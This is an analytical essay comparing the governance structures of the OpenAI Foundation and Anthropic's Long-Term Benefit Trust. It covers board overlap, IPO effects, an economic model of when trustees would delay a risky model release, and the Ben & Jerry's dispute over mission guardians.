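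But the overlap weakens the Foundation's main power. Suppose the company's board approved a release in October 2025 and the model then caused serious harm. The Foundation's board would have to decide whether to remove the directors responsible, and seven of its eight members would be judging their own decision. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

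Directors on both boards also have two sets of legal duties, as the venture capitalists on the Trados board did. They must serve the charitable mission as Foundation directors, and usually must also weigh stockholders' interests as company directors. The mission-only rule aligns these duties for safety decisions, so the legal conflict is greatest on other matters, such as prices or the terms of a fundraising round. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to receive annual training on the two roles. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

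The agreements also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI instead added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed its second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, and he attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that Christiano announced his appointment by warning of a significant near-term risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI. Christiano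 thought that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Because he holds this view publicly, he seems unlikely to defer to managers on safety.

Christiano's appointment satisfied Delaware's requirement for two directors who serve only the Foundation. California's wording is less clear because it refers to a "current" Foundation director, and OpenAI had said that one of its directors would "transition" off the company's board. The appointment did not change the number of people who sit on both boards. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

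Two extra votes could still matter in a close dispute, such as one over dismissing the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk. Schizer found that dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously it required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, which briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023.

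With eight non-employee directors on the company's board, dismissing the chief executive would take six votes, so a four-to-four split would not be enough. But if Kolter and Christiano sided with the four who wanted a dismissal, they would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If a simple majority is enough there, they could replace the company directors who disagreed and then dismiss the chief executive. This drastic step would not be possible if the two boards were identical.

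### Plans for a public offering

OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for an IPO in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) quotes the company saying "it may be a while". In September, the company ruled out an IPO that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December 1, the date had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI had also lowered its fundraising targets because investors were less interested than it had expected.

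Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it could reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company. That would make it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a public offering.

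Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements if its structure makes a reasonable valuation hard to achieve.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The table describes Anthropic after its IPO in November 2026 and OpenAI after Christiano's appointment in September 2026.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
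|---|---|---|
| Share of seats | All | Four of seven, one of which needs additional approval |
| Financial stake | 26% at closing in October 2025, plus a warrant | None |
| Overlap of people | All but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board | No trustee listed in October 2026 was a company director |
| Who can override | Shareholders can remove up to a third of directors a year by a two-thirds vote, but cannot choose replacements; only the Foundation can give up its Class N stock | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading; exact terms unclear |
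| Public official who can enforce | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None with a specific role; the company and some large stockholders can enforce the trust's terms |

The Foundation has a stronger legal position than Anthropic's trust on board seats, protection from investors and public enforcement, but Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, financially and personally. In June 2026, Fried preferred Anthropic's design, mainly because a supermajority of its investors could end the trust at the time, which he thought would discourage trustees from going too far. The changes before Anthropic's IPO may have moved that power to other people.

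The Foundation's stake is also large enough for it to sue the company's directors over their balancing duty, which Anthropic's trust apparently cannot do with its single share. However, most of the people who would decide whether the Foundation should sue also sit on the company's board.

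## The case that a trust improves a board's decisions

Supporters of a trust point out that directors of a public benefit corporation may put outsiders first, but shareholders who lose money as a result can dismiss them. In 2023 Anthropic described its trust as "a different kind of stockholder" and predicted that it would lead to "better decision making when the stakes are highest".

The prediction applies to few decisions. Anthropic said that public benefit and commercial success are compatible in most daily decisions and often support each other, because safety research requires frontier models and frontier models require revenue. Morley and colleagues, its outside lawyers, attributed the same belief to the founders. On this view, the trust matters when the company could profit by doing serious harm to people outside it. Both accounts come from Anthropic or its lawyers, but readers can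 check the reasoning with numbers.

### A release that pays shareholders and endangers outsiders

Suppose that releasing a new model would earn a company $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $400 billion of harm. The company would bear $40 billion of that harm through lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders would bear the other $360 billion. To keep the sums simple, suppose too that delaying the release would remove the risk but forfeit the whole $2 billion.

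Shareholders can expect to gain $1.6 billion from the release ($2 billion minus 1% of $40 billion), while outsiders can expect to lose $3.6 billion (1% of $360 billion). Taken together, they can expect to lose $2 billion.

A director who cares only about shareholders votes to release. Directors vote to delay if they give outsiders' losses more than about 44% (1.6 divided by 3.6) of the weight they give shareholders' money, so a director who cares equally about everyone's money votes to delay.

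The test comes from two economists, Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In their model, a company chooses between a "clean" action that does no damage and a "dirty" action that earns more but damages outsiders. A person who feels responsible for the choice puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage. That person chooses the clean action if

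λ > (profit from dirty − profit from clean) ÷ damage.

Hart and Zingales applied this calculation to founders and shareholders, but it works the same way for a director. A small change in the probability of an accident changes the result considerably.

| Chance of accident | Shareholders' expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss | Weight on outsiders above which a director prefers delay |
|---|---|---|---|
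| 0.25% | $1.9 billion | $0.9 billion | Over 200% |
| 0.5% | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 100% |
| 1% | $1.6 billion | $3.6 billion | 44% |
| 2% | $1.2 billion | $7.2 billion | 17% |
| 5% | Nothing | $18 billion | 0% |

A trust can improve the decision whether to release only if the risk is between 0.5% and 5%. Below that range, even a director who counts harm to outsiders in full would prefer to release, and above it, shareholders themselves would want to wait. Hart and Zingales proved a general version of this result. They showed that all shareholders agree if the clean action is also the more profitable one, or if it would cost them more than the damage it prevents.

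Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe precisely. Directors who want revenue will be tempted to believe lower estimates, so the weight they give to outsiders' interests can also affect how hard they look for danger.

### Which decisions a trust should change

Careful testing is one of Anthropic's examples of what the trust should encourage, and the case for it is stronger than the case for delay. Suppose a test would reliably reveal whether the model in the example is dangerous, but would hold up the release long enough to cost $500 million in sales. If the test found a danger, the company would cancel the release and lose the remaining $1.5 billion.

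Shareholders can expect about $1.485 billion with the test and $1.6 billion without it, so they would skip it to gain about $115 million. Testing would spare outsiders an expected loss of $3.6 billion. A director who gave outsiders' interests just 4% of the weight of shareholders' interests would insist on the test, so a trust would not need to find exceptionally selfless directors to change this decision.

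Anthropic's other example is protecting its models against theft by a nation state. Again, the company pays the whole cost of the protection, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others.

A trust should leave most other decisions alone. If a fault in a model annoys customers and also endangers the public, the company already has a commercial reason to fix it. A trust also shouldn't turn the company into a charity. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let their shareholders decide what to give away. Hart and Zingales agree when shareholders can do the same good just as well themselves, as with a donation, but disagree when the damage can't be undone later. They give the example of Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass killings. Paying shareholders the profit so they can fund gun control may achieve less than not selling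 the magazines. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, since shareholders could not repair $360 billion of damage with a $1.6 billion gain.

If another company were certain to cause the same accident anyway, delay would cost shareholders $1.6 billion and protect nobody. The less likely that is, the more harm delay can be expected to prevent. A director who counts harm to outsiders in full should delay only if the chance that a rival would cause the same harm is below about 56%. Above that level, the expected harm prevented is less than the $1.6 billion cost.

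Anthropic seems to accept much of this reasoning. Mowshowitz interprets its October 2026 filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. That position may be right about any single release, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to go ahead. Two companies that each expect the other to release will both release, even if both would rather wait. The trust's directors could ask for evidence that a rival is close behind and press Anthropic to support rules that bind every company.

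### Would far-sighted investors want the same caution?

Patient investors would not necessarily insist on safety, even though disasters are bad for business. They would count the lawsuits and lost customers, but the example already subtracts those costs. At a 1% risk, shareholders would want to delay only if the company bore at least half of the harm, or $200 billion, and their patience does not make the company liable for more of it. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so beyond a certain point they bear a smaller fraction of the harm as the catastrophe gets worse.

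A better version of the objection is that investors have consciences. Hart and Zingales point out that people pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken, and ask why those people would not want the companies they own to do the same. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they describe a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, some of it supporting actions that may reduce a company's market value.

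These ethical concerns may not affect the share price. The 2017 model assumes that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so an investor who would vote for the clean action will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company. That assumption would explain why many decent people own tobacco shares. If it is right, a board cannot learn about its investors' ethics from its share price.

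Hart and Zingales would solve this by letting shareholders vote on company policy, not by setting up a trust. Their remedy would do little at Anthropic, where the co-founders already control the general vote. The trust is closer to another part of their model, in which a founder about to sell her company chooses how others will govern it because she cares what it does after she loses control.

Some investors own shares across the whole economy and would lose on their other holdings if an AI company caused a disaster. They would bear more than a tenth of the harm. But Delaware directors do not have to protect an investor's other holdings, as the Meta case confirmed, and protecting those holdings would still not account for harm to victims who own no shares. Hart and Zingales add that managers who served such investors might also exploit the joint monopoly power of the companies those investors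 own.

The argument from externalities therefore still holds despite the objection, at least for very large harms. It shows that investors would choose too little caution, but not that a trust would choose the right amount. To bring about the right amount, the trust would have to change how directors vote.

### Choosing different directors

The most direct way for a trust to improve a board's decisions is to elect directors who already give outsiders more weight. In the example, if the three founder-elected directors all favoured release, the trust's four would all have to vote against it to stop it. If just one of them gave outsiders a weight of 40%, the release would go ahead.

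The trust needs approval to fill one of its four seats, the "designated" seat. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and send the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on this committee. Management therefore has some influence over the seat that gives the trust its majority, although it can't fill the seat with its own candidate.

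Anthropic presents Vas Narasimhan's appointment as an example of what the trust looks for, stressing that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. A drug company's chief executive knows what it is like to hold back a lucrative product until the trials finish. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026.

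The appointments of Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings are weak evidence that the trust chooses differently from investors. All three have held senior posts at large companies, and ordinary shareholders often elect people like them. They may still give the public more weight than an investor's nominee would, but we can't tell from their careers alone. The trustees could make the difference clearer by filling the vacant seat with someone known mainly for work on AI risk.

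### Keeping their seats after an unpopular vote

Directors may abandon good intentions if they expect to be punished for acting on them. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

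A public benefit corporation's directors could lawfully refuse such an offer. But if they answered only to ordinary shareholders, those who had missed a large profit could vote to replace them with directors who would sell. Ordinary shareholders could not vote out the directors a trust elects.

At Anthropic, the founders' shares would now prevent public investors from removing a director against the founders' wishes even if the trust did not exist. For the time being, the trust mainly protects its directors from the founders, two of whom run the company. Hastings could vote against a release that Dario Amodei wanted, and Amodei and the other founders could not use their 50.1% to remove Hastings.

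The protection from investors will matter more once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. This arrangement was once a common defense against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one election.

Stout, a corporate law scholar writing in 2007, thought that boards with more independence from shareholders make more informed decisions and encourage people to commit to a company, but she accepted that independence also worsens agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when managers serve themselves. Hart and Zingales share the worry that directors could pass off self-interest as ethics. A director might, for example, blame safety concerns for a delay that bad management had caused. Trustees can dismiss such a director, but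 only if they can distinguish self-interest from ethics.

### Expecting the trustees' questions

A trust might also influence decisions without removing anyone. Managers who expect four directors to ask for a safety evaluation have a reason to complete it before the meeting. Directors who expect trustees to ask about a vote have a reason to think through their answer. Psychologists have tested whether people make better judgments when they expect to have to justify them.

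The 2015 article *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs* describes a similar effect inside ordinary companies. The board has the final say in disputes, so people lower down try to settle them before someone has them "kicked upstairs". At Anthropic, a research team and a sales team that disagreed about a release date might compromise on more testing if they thought the board would otherwise impose it.

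The trustees need information to ask good questions. Besides receiving advance notice of certain transactions, trustees could in 2023 request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe. The company could refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or because a request would cost far more than the trust stood to gain. The right is broad on paper, but trustees have to make a request, and those who have never heard of a problem may not know what to ask for.

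The trust's largest effect could be to make managers fear the trustees' reaction, since that fear could influence hundreds of decisions that never reach a vote. This effect is also the easiest to overstate, because outsiders would see few removals whether managers respected the trust or ignored it.

### Promises that others can believe

Staff, customers and governments have reason to doubt an AI company's promise to put safety first if investors could later make the company break it. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while letting investors profit.

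In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Blair and Stout give an economic reason why such commitments can be valuable. Many people make contributions to a company that they cannot easily take elsewhere. An engineer may spend years learning a system that only one employer uses, and no contract can specify in advance what share of the success the engineer deserves. If shareholders controlled everything, they could wait until the work was done and keep the rewards. Blair and Stout argue that everyone involved, shareholders included, therefore benefits from giving control to a board that none of them commands, an arrangement they call a "mediating hierarchy". *Team Production Revisited* (2021) found that the theory still described companies well, despite the growth of shareholder power.

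The theory fits Anthropic's employees best. Someone who takes a job there because of its mission is making an investment that the company could later betray by abandoning that mission, and a trust makes that harder. Business customers who build products around Claude are in a somewhat similar position.

Blair and Stout's theory fits the public poorly, because their board mediates among people who have invested in the company, and most of those whom an AI accident could hurt have invested nothing. *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) adds that the theory is better at explaining who should decide than what they should aim for. Blair and Stout also thought that neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should control directors directly. Their argument supports protecting the board from investors, but does not clearly support giving a new body the power to dismiss most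 directors. If that power subjected directors to conflicting demands, it could make their decisions worse.

A believable promise can still help the public indirectly, by changing what is profitable. Suppose that in the release example, skipping the delay would break a public commitment and cost the company staff and contracts worth $1.6 billion. Shareholders would then gain nothing from skipping it, and even a director who cared only about them would have no reason to do so. Governments could add to this pressure by trusting a company's safety claims only as long as its trustees confirmed them.

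Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat annually, ends with a commentary from the trust. This goes further than Delaware law requires. Anthropic (2026) emphasises that the trustees hold no equity, so they have no financial reason to flatter the company. Published criticism from them would hurt Anthropic, which is why their praise could be worth having.

How credible the promise is depends on how easily others can override the trust and on what happens when keeping the promise is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come if public benefit became costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors watch whether the people with authority to pause a release keep that authority after the company misses a revenue target.

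## The case that two masters make a board decide worse

A board that can refuse its investors for good reasons can also refuse them for bad ones. Critics of dual accountability doubt that anyone could tell the good reasons from the bad, because a company's accounts show its profit but not its benefit to humanity. They also expect directors elected by different groups to pursue different goals for the company.

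### Several goals and no common measure

The financial economist Michael Jensen made the best-known version of the first complaint in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued that nobody can maximize two things at once without a rule for how much of one to give up for the other, and instructions to serve shareholders, workers and the public rarely include such a rule. Jensen concluded that a manager with several goals effectively has none.

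If an AI company's chief executive rushes out a model, she can say that the revenue will pay for safety research. If she overpays for a smaller rival, she can say that she has kept dangerous technology away from careless developers. Either explanation might be true, but a board with no agreed way to weigh profit against safety cannot show that she was wrong.

Jensen thought that maximizing a company's value serves society only when there are no monopolies or externalities, and he left those problems to governments. Supporters of a trust start from a very large externality that governments have not dealt with, so his case for a single goal is weakest where they want the trust to act. His worry about accountability remains, because knowing that profit is a bad measure of success when outsiders are harmed does not give the board a better one. Abolishing Anthropic's trust would not solve this,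 because the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance three interests whoever elects them.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a legal version of this complaint in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that letting managers consider stakeholders mainly protects the managers, because it gives them an excuse for disappointing shareholders without giving stakeholders any power over them. A trust answers part of this objection because it lets someone other than the shareholders dismiss directors, but the trustees have the same measurement problem as everyone else.

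### Shared control

In *Corporate Governance* (2001), the economist Jean Tirole expected that sharing control between investors and others would lead to deadlock and make capital more expensive. Suppose a company needs $10 billion for a data center that should return $11 billion. If investors expect trustees to give up $2 billion of that return for safety, they expect to get back only $9 billion and will not pay for the data center, even if the public would gain far more than $2 billion from the precautions.

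Another theory, common agency, is about one agent who works for several principals. In the economist Avinash Dixit's version from the 1990s, a single principal gives the agent a share 1/(1 + k) of the value of the result, where k grows with the agent's dislike of risk and with the role of luck. If n principals set their rewards separately, the agent's combined share falls to 1/(1 + nk). With k equal to 1, the agent gets half of the value when there is one principal and a third when there are two. The share falls because each principal reduces its reward to avoid paying the agent for bearing risk, without taking into account that the others are doing the same.

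The model doesn't fit Anthropic well. Each director has only one elector, so the agent with two principals is the chief executive, who reports to the whole board. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also one of the seven founders who choose three of the directors, so he helps choose some of the people he reports to. Deadlock is also less likely than Tirole's argument suggests, because a full board of seven can always settle a yes-or-no question if everyone votes.

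### Guardians who do too much

The law paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) applies these worries to AI companies in the most detail. It is about "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say that guardians give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because nobody can design rewards for achieving a goal as open-ended as the good of humanity, and investors cannot dismiss guardians who go wrong.

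They fear "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of their own aims. They found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control those companies rely on the companies' profits.

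Investors could not remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and Fried and Reiter conclude that both companies suffered double trouble. At OpenAI, this happened in November 2023, when directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The record at Ben & Jerry's is longer. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes.

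### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed to give the subsidiary an eleven-seat board with limited powers. Nine seats belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

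Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their conflicts private for about twenty years. According to the board, Unilever dropped a 2008 plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected.

The public conflict concerned Avi Zinger, who had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. His territory included areas that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The board wanted to end sales there, but Zinger could not legally do so because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of their location. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

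The announcement also said the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC the statement did not reflect its position. The subsidiary had two policies on the same day, roughly as Tirole's theory predicts when control is split.

More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and so did a group of Unilever's investors.

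In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to run the business permanently in Israel and the disputed areas, under Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, settled that December, and sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement. Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025.

Magnum then imposed a nine-year limit on service that disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. The owner thus got rid of directors it supposedly could not remove. Fried and Reiter reply that the former directors are challenging the changes in court, and that everyone, including Unilever, had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years.

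### How much the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value in a very short period around the announcement. They acknowledge that the company released disappointing financial results around the same time. The news article they cite for the fall appeared on July 22, three days after the announcement, with a headline attributing the fall to rising commodity prices.

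Gioino gives larger figures, with a fall of 8% in the first week and of more than a fifth, or $20 billion to $26 billion, over six months. The six months run into January 2022, when news broke that GSK had rejected Unilever's £50 billion bid for its consumer health business. Unilever's shares fell by about 7% on the next trading day. The activist investor Nelson Peltz was also buying shares in Unilever by then, and had advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. When Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, a Reuters headline linked it to the "GSK debacle" and Peltz's arrival.

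The states' sales were too small to explain much. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a thousandth of the company. Gioino puts the total for all the states at almost $1 billion, which is below 1% of the company. Other investors could also buy what the funds sold.

The known payments were smaller still. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers. These commitments come to about $25 million, not counting legal fees, lost sales and managers' time.

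The dispute may well have caused part of the fall in the first few days. Fried and Reiter could have estimated how much by comparing Unilever with similar companies between the announcement and the results, but they did not. Their evidence shows that the guardians caused Unilever serious trouble, but not that they cost it billions of dollars.

### When a loss for shareholders is not a mistake

Even a large loss for investors would not prove that the directors decided badly. Fried and Reiter accept that if guardians hurt investors but advance their mission, one might say the arrangement worked as intended.

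In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, directors who delayed the release would cost shareholders an expected $1.6 billion and spare outsiders an expected $3.6 billion. Yet 99 times out of 100 the model would have caused no catastrophe, so anyone who judged the board by the company's share price would count nearly every such delay as a failure.

Fried and Reiter's argument therefore depends more on their claim that the guardians defeated their own mission. That claim is mostly right about Ben & Jerry's. Before the dispute, the directors could refuse to renew Zinger's license, but afterwards he owned the business and needed no renewal. However, he did not receive the English trademarks, and the directors won money for causes they supported. He would also have kept selling in the disputed areas if the directors had done nothing.

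*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, arguing that the two-level structure left the subsidiary's mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. Both readings fit the facts, since the directors could start a fight with the parent but lacked the power to win it. More power might have helped them achieve their aim, but it would have made them more dangerous to investors.

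The directors' decision also looks poor given what they could have known in July 2021. The Israeli law and the state boycott laws were already in force. Unilever controlled operations and had objected to the plan before the announcement. A careful board would have asked how Unilever might get around its decision. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

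They also doubt that either company would have had its crisis if its directors had answered to people whose money was at risk. That is plausible for these disputes, but ordinary boards make expensive mistakes too. Unilever's own board, which answered to shareholders, oversaw the GSK bid, and the share price fell about as sharply on that news as it had in July 2021.

Anthropic's trustees are harder to police than the Ben & Jerry's directors because their mission, "the long-term benefit of humanity", could cover almost any decision about AI. Ben & Jerry's mission was fairly specific, covering matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's charter called that mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter can therefore argue that the board went beyond its mandate when it took a position on Israel.

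### Who can stop Anthropic's trustees now

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic much less likely than OpenAI to suffer double trouble. The trust's purposes include the stockholders' financial interests, so its trustees never have to ignore profit. The trust also had fewer powers than the OpenAI Foundation, and its directors might not have been able to decide everything on their own. Most importantly, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that trustees facing strong investor opposition would "back off" to keep their positions.

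Fried and Reiter noted that the founders could use their shares to obstruct the kill switch, but expected new financing or an IPO to dilute those shares. The offering instead protected the founders' votes from dilution and ended outside investors' separate vote for a director.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, investors no longer control that power. How much this matters depends on what the founders want. Suppose the trust's directors blocked a lucrative release that both the founders and outside investors favored. If employees joined the founders in overruling the trust, investors would get the release. But if the founders agreed with the directors' decision, investors could not overturn it.

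Suppose the trust's directors moved to dismiss Dario Amodei because he had concealed a safety problem. The founders could try to use the override to protect him, even if investors wanted him gone. An override that once limited the trustees' power over investors' money could therefore limit their power over management, protecting managers in the way Bebchuk and Tallarita warned about.

The founders have a financial reason to restrain reckless trustees, but a weaker one than outside investors have. With their combined stake, the founders would bear about ten cents of each dollar the company lost, and only two cents after giving away the stock they have pledged.

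On Mowshowitz's reading, Fried and Reiter's main reason for preferring Anthropic's design no longer applies after the offering. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" when investors have no kill switch, so Anthropic's trustees would now count as fully insulated, like the guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. In practice, Anthropic's trustees would still be less free, because insiders could overrule them.

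### What investors made of the structure

Analysts had identified control as a risk before Anthropic published its prospectus. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, but said it could fall as far as 5.5 or rise only to 8.5 once the details were known, the widest range in its scorecard. Two of the unknowns were whether the founders would gain control through special shares and whether the trust would keep its status.

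Commentary on the offering focused on who would win a conflict. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who "actually gets to say no" when commercial interests conflict with the mission. A TechCrunch report that 凤凰网 summarized in Chinese called the structure's dynamics hard to predict. Tallarita also discussed the filing with Frazier (2026) in the podcast episode *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, which treats the arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance.

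Fried told Gioino in June that, in practice, a trust can slow a company down. Managers and investors must now win over the trust or its directors as well as each other, which in a fast-moving business "can throw sand in the gears". He expected few companies to copy Anthropic's structure unless it worked for 10 or 15 years. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI after the 2023 crisis, founded companies without guardians.

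Investors bought Anthropic's shares all the same. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that the company had already raised $141 billion and still held most of it. Tirole's warning about scarce capital has not come true so far, although investors might have paid more for the same company without a trust. The earlier investors also bought when a supermajority of stockholders could still end the trust, so their willingness to pay is little evidence of what investors think of the new arrangement. The offering price doesn't show whether the trust lowered what investors would pay either, because it also reflects Anthropic's growth and the founders' control.

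Shareholders who cannot choose directors can still refuse to provide more money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. Mowshowitz is more optimistic about its finances, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, about six times the cash Anthropic had before the offering. If it needs new investors to help pay for those commitments, its directors will have to care what those investors think, regardless of who elected the board.

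## The case that trustees are too weak or answer to no one

While Fried and Reiter fear that trustees will do too much, many people who worry about AI safety fear that Anthropic's trustees will do too little, because they have little power and others can take it away. Other critics object that nobody outside the trust can dismiss a trustee for bad judgment, and some of them would rather have governments do the trustees' job.

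### Power that others can take away

In a 2024 forum post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, drew attention to the stockholders' power to override the trust. He thought this power could matter even if stockholders never used it, because trustees might avoid unpopular decisions if they expected to lose their positions over them.

Suppose the trustees could stop the dangerous release in the earlier example. Stopping it would spare outsiders an expected $3.6 billion, but there is a 40% chance that others would then abolish the trust. If the trustees also expect a later chance to spare outsiders $10 billion, acting now creates an expected loss of $4 billion, so they do better to let the release go ahead. They could reason the same way at every decision, as long as they believed a bigger one was coming.

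Stein-Perlman also could not see how publishing the override's secret percentages would hurt Anthropic unless they made the trust look weak. The suspicion was fair, but the figures in the company's earlier charters, 75% and 85%, are not especially embarrassing.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the threat to it since the initial public offering comes more from insiders than from investors. A trustee who wanted to act against Dario Amodei would have to consider how his co-founders and staff would respond. The founders' 50.1% vote also fills three board seats, so they need only one of the trust's four directors to win a vote of the full board.

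Trustees have no authority over strategy, and they depend on the company for most of what they know. In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised the trustees prompt results from safety evaluations and a quarterly report on how well it was following the policy. These reports are useful, but they come from the company the trustees are supposed to check. If a report lists 40 safety tests, all passed, a trustee has no easy way to learn that the list once had 50. At least two of the trustees also run other organizations, which limits their time to investigate.

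The trustees have been slow to use the power they do have. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, examined Anthropic's charter of May 2024. Under that charter, the trust would elect three of the five directors from May 2027, or from eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion if that came sooner. Anthropic appeared to have passed $6 billion by the first half of 2024, so by the chapter's estimate the trust would have its majority by 2025 at the latest. By the end of 2025 the trust had appointed two directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. The trustees may have been content with the other directors, but managers have less reason to fear a right that the trustees are slow to use.

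### A good-governance body

Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In 2023, Morley and colleagues described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The four serving in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Paul Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

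The description is a little unfair to Ben Bernanke, who publicly recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It is also a little unfair to Christopher Stubbs, who trained as a scientist. But someone can care about a risk without being able to assess a company's evidence about it.

A good-governance body could handle some safety problems well. If a chief executive hid a failed test from the board, trustees would not need to understand the test to see that he should be removed. They would find it harder to spot a problem if he showed them everything but the tests were too easy.

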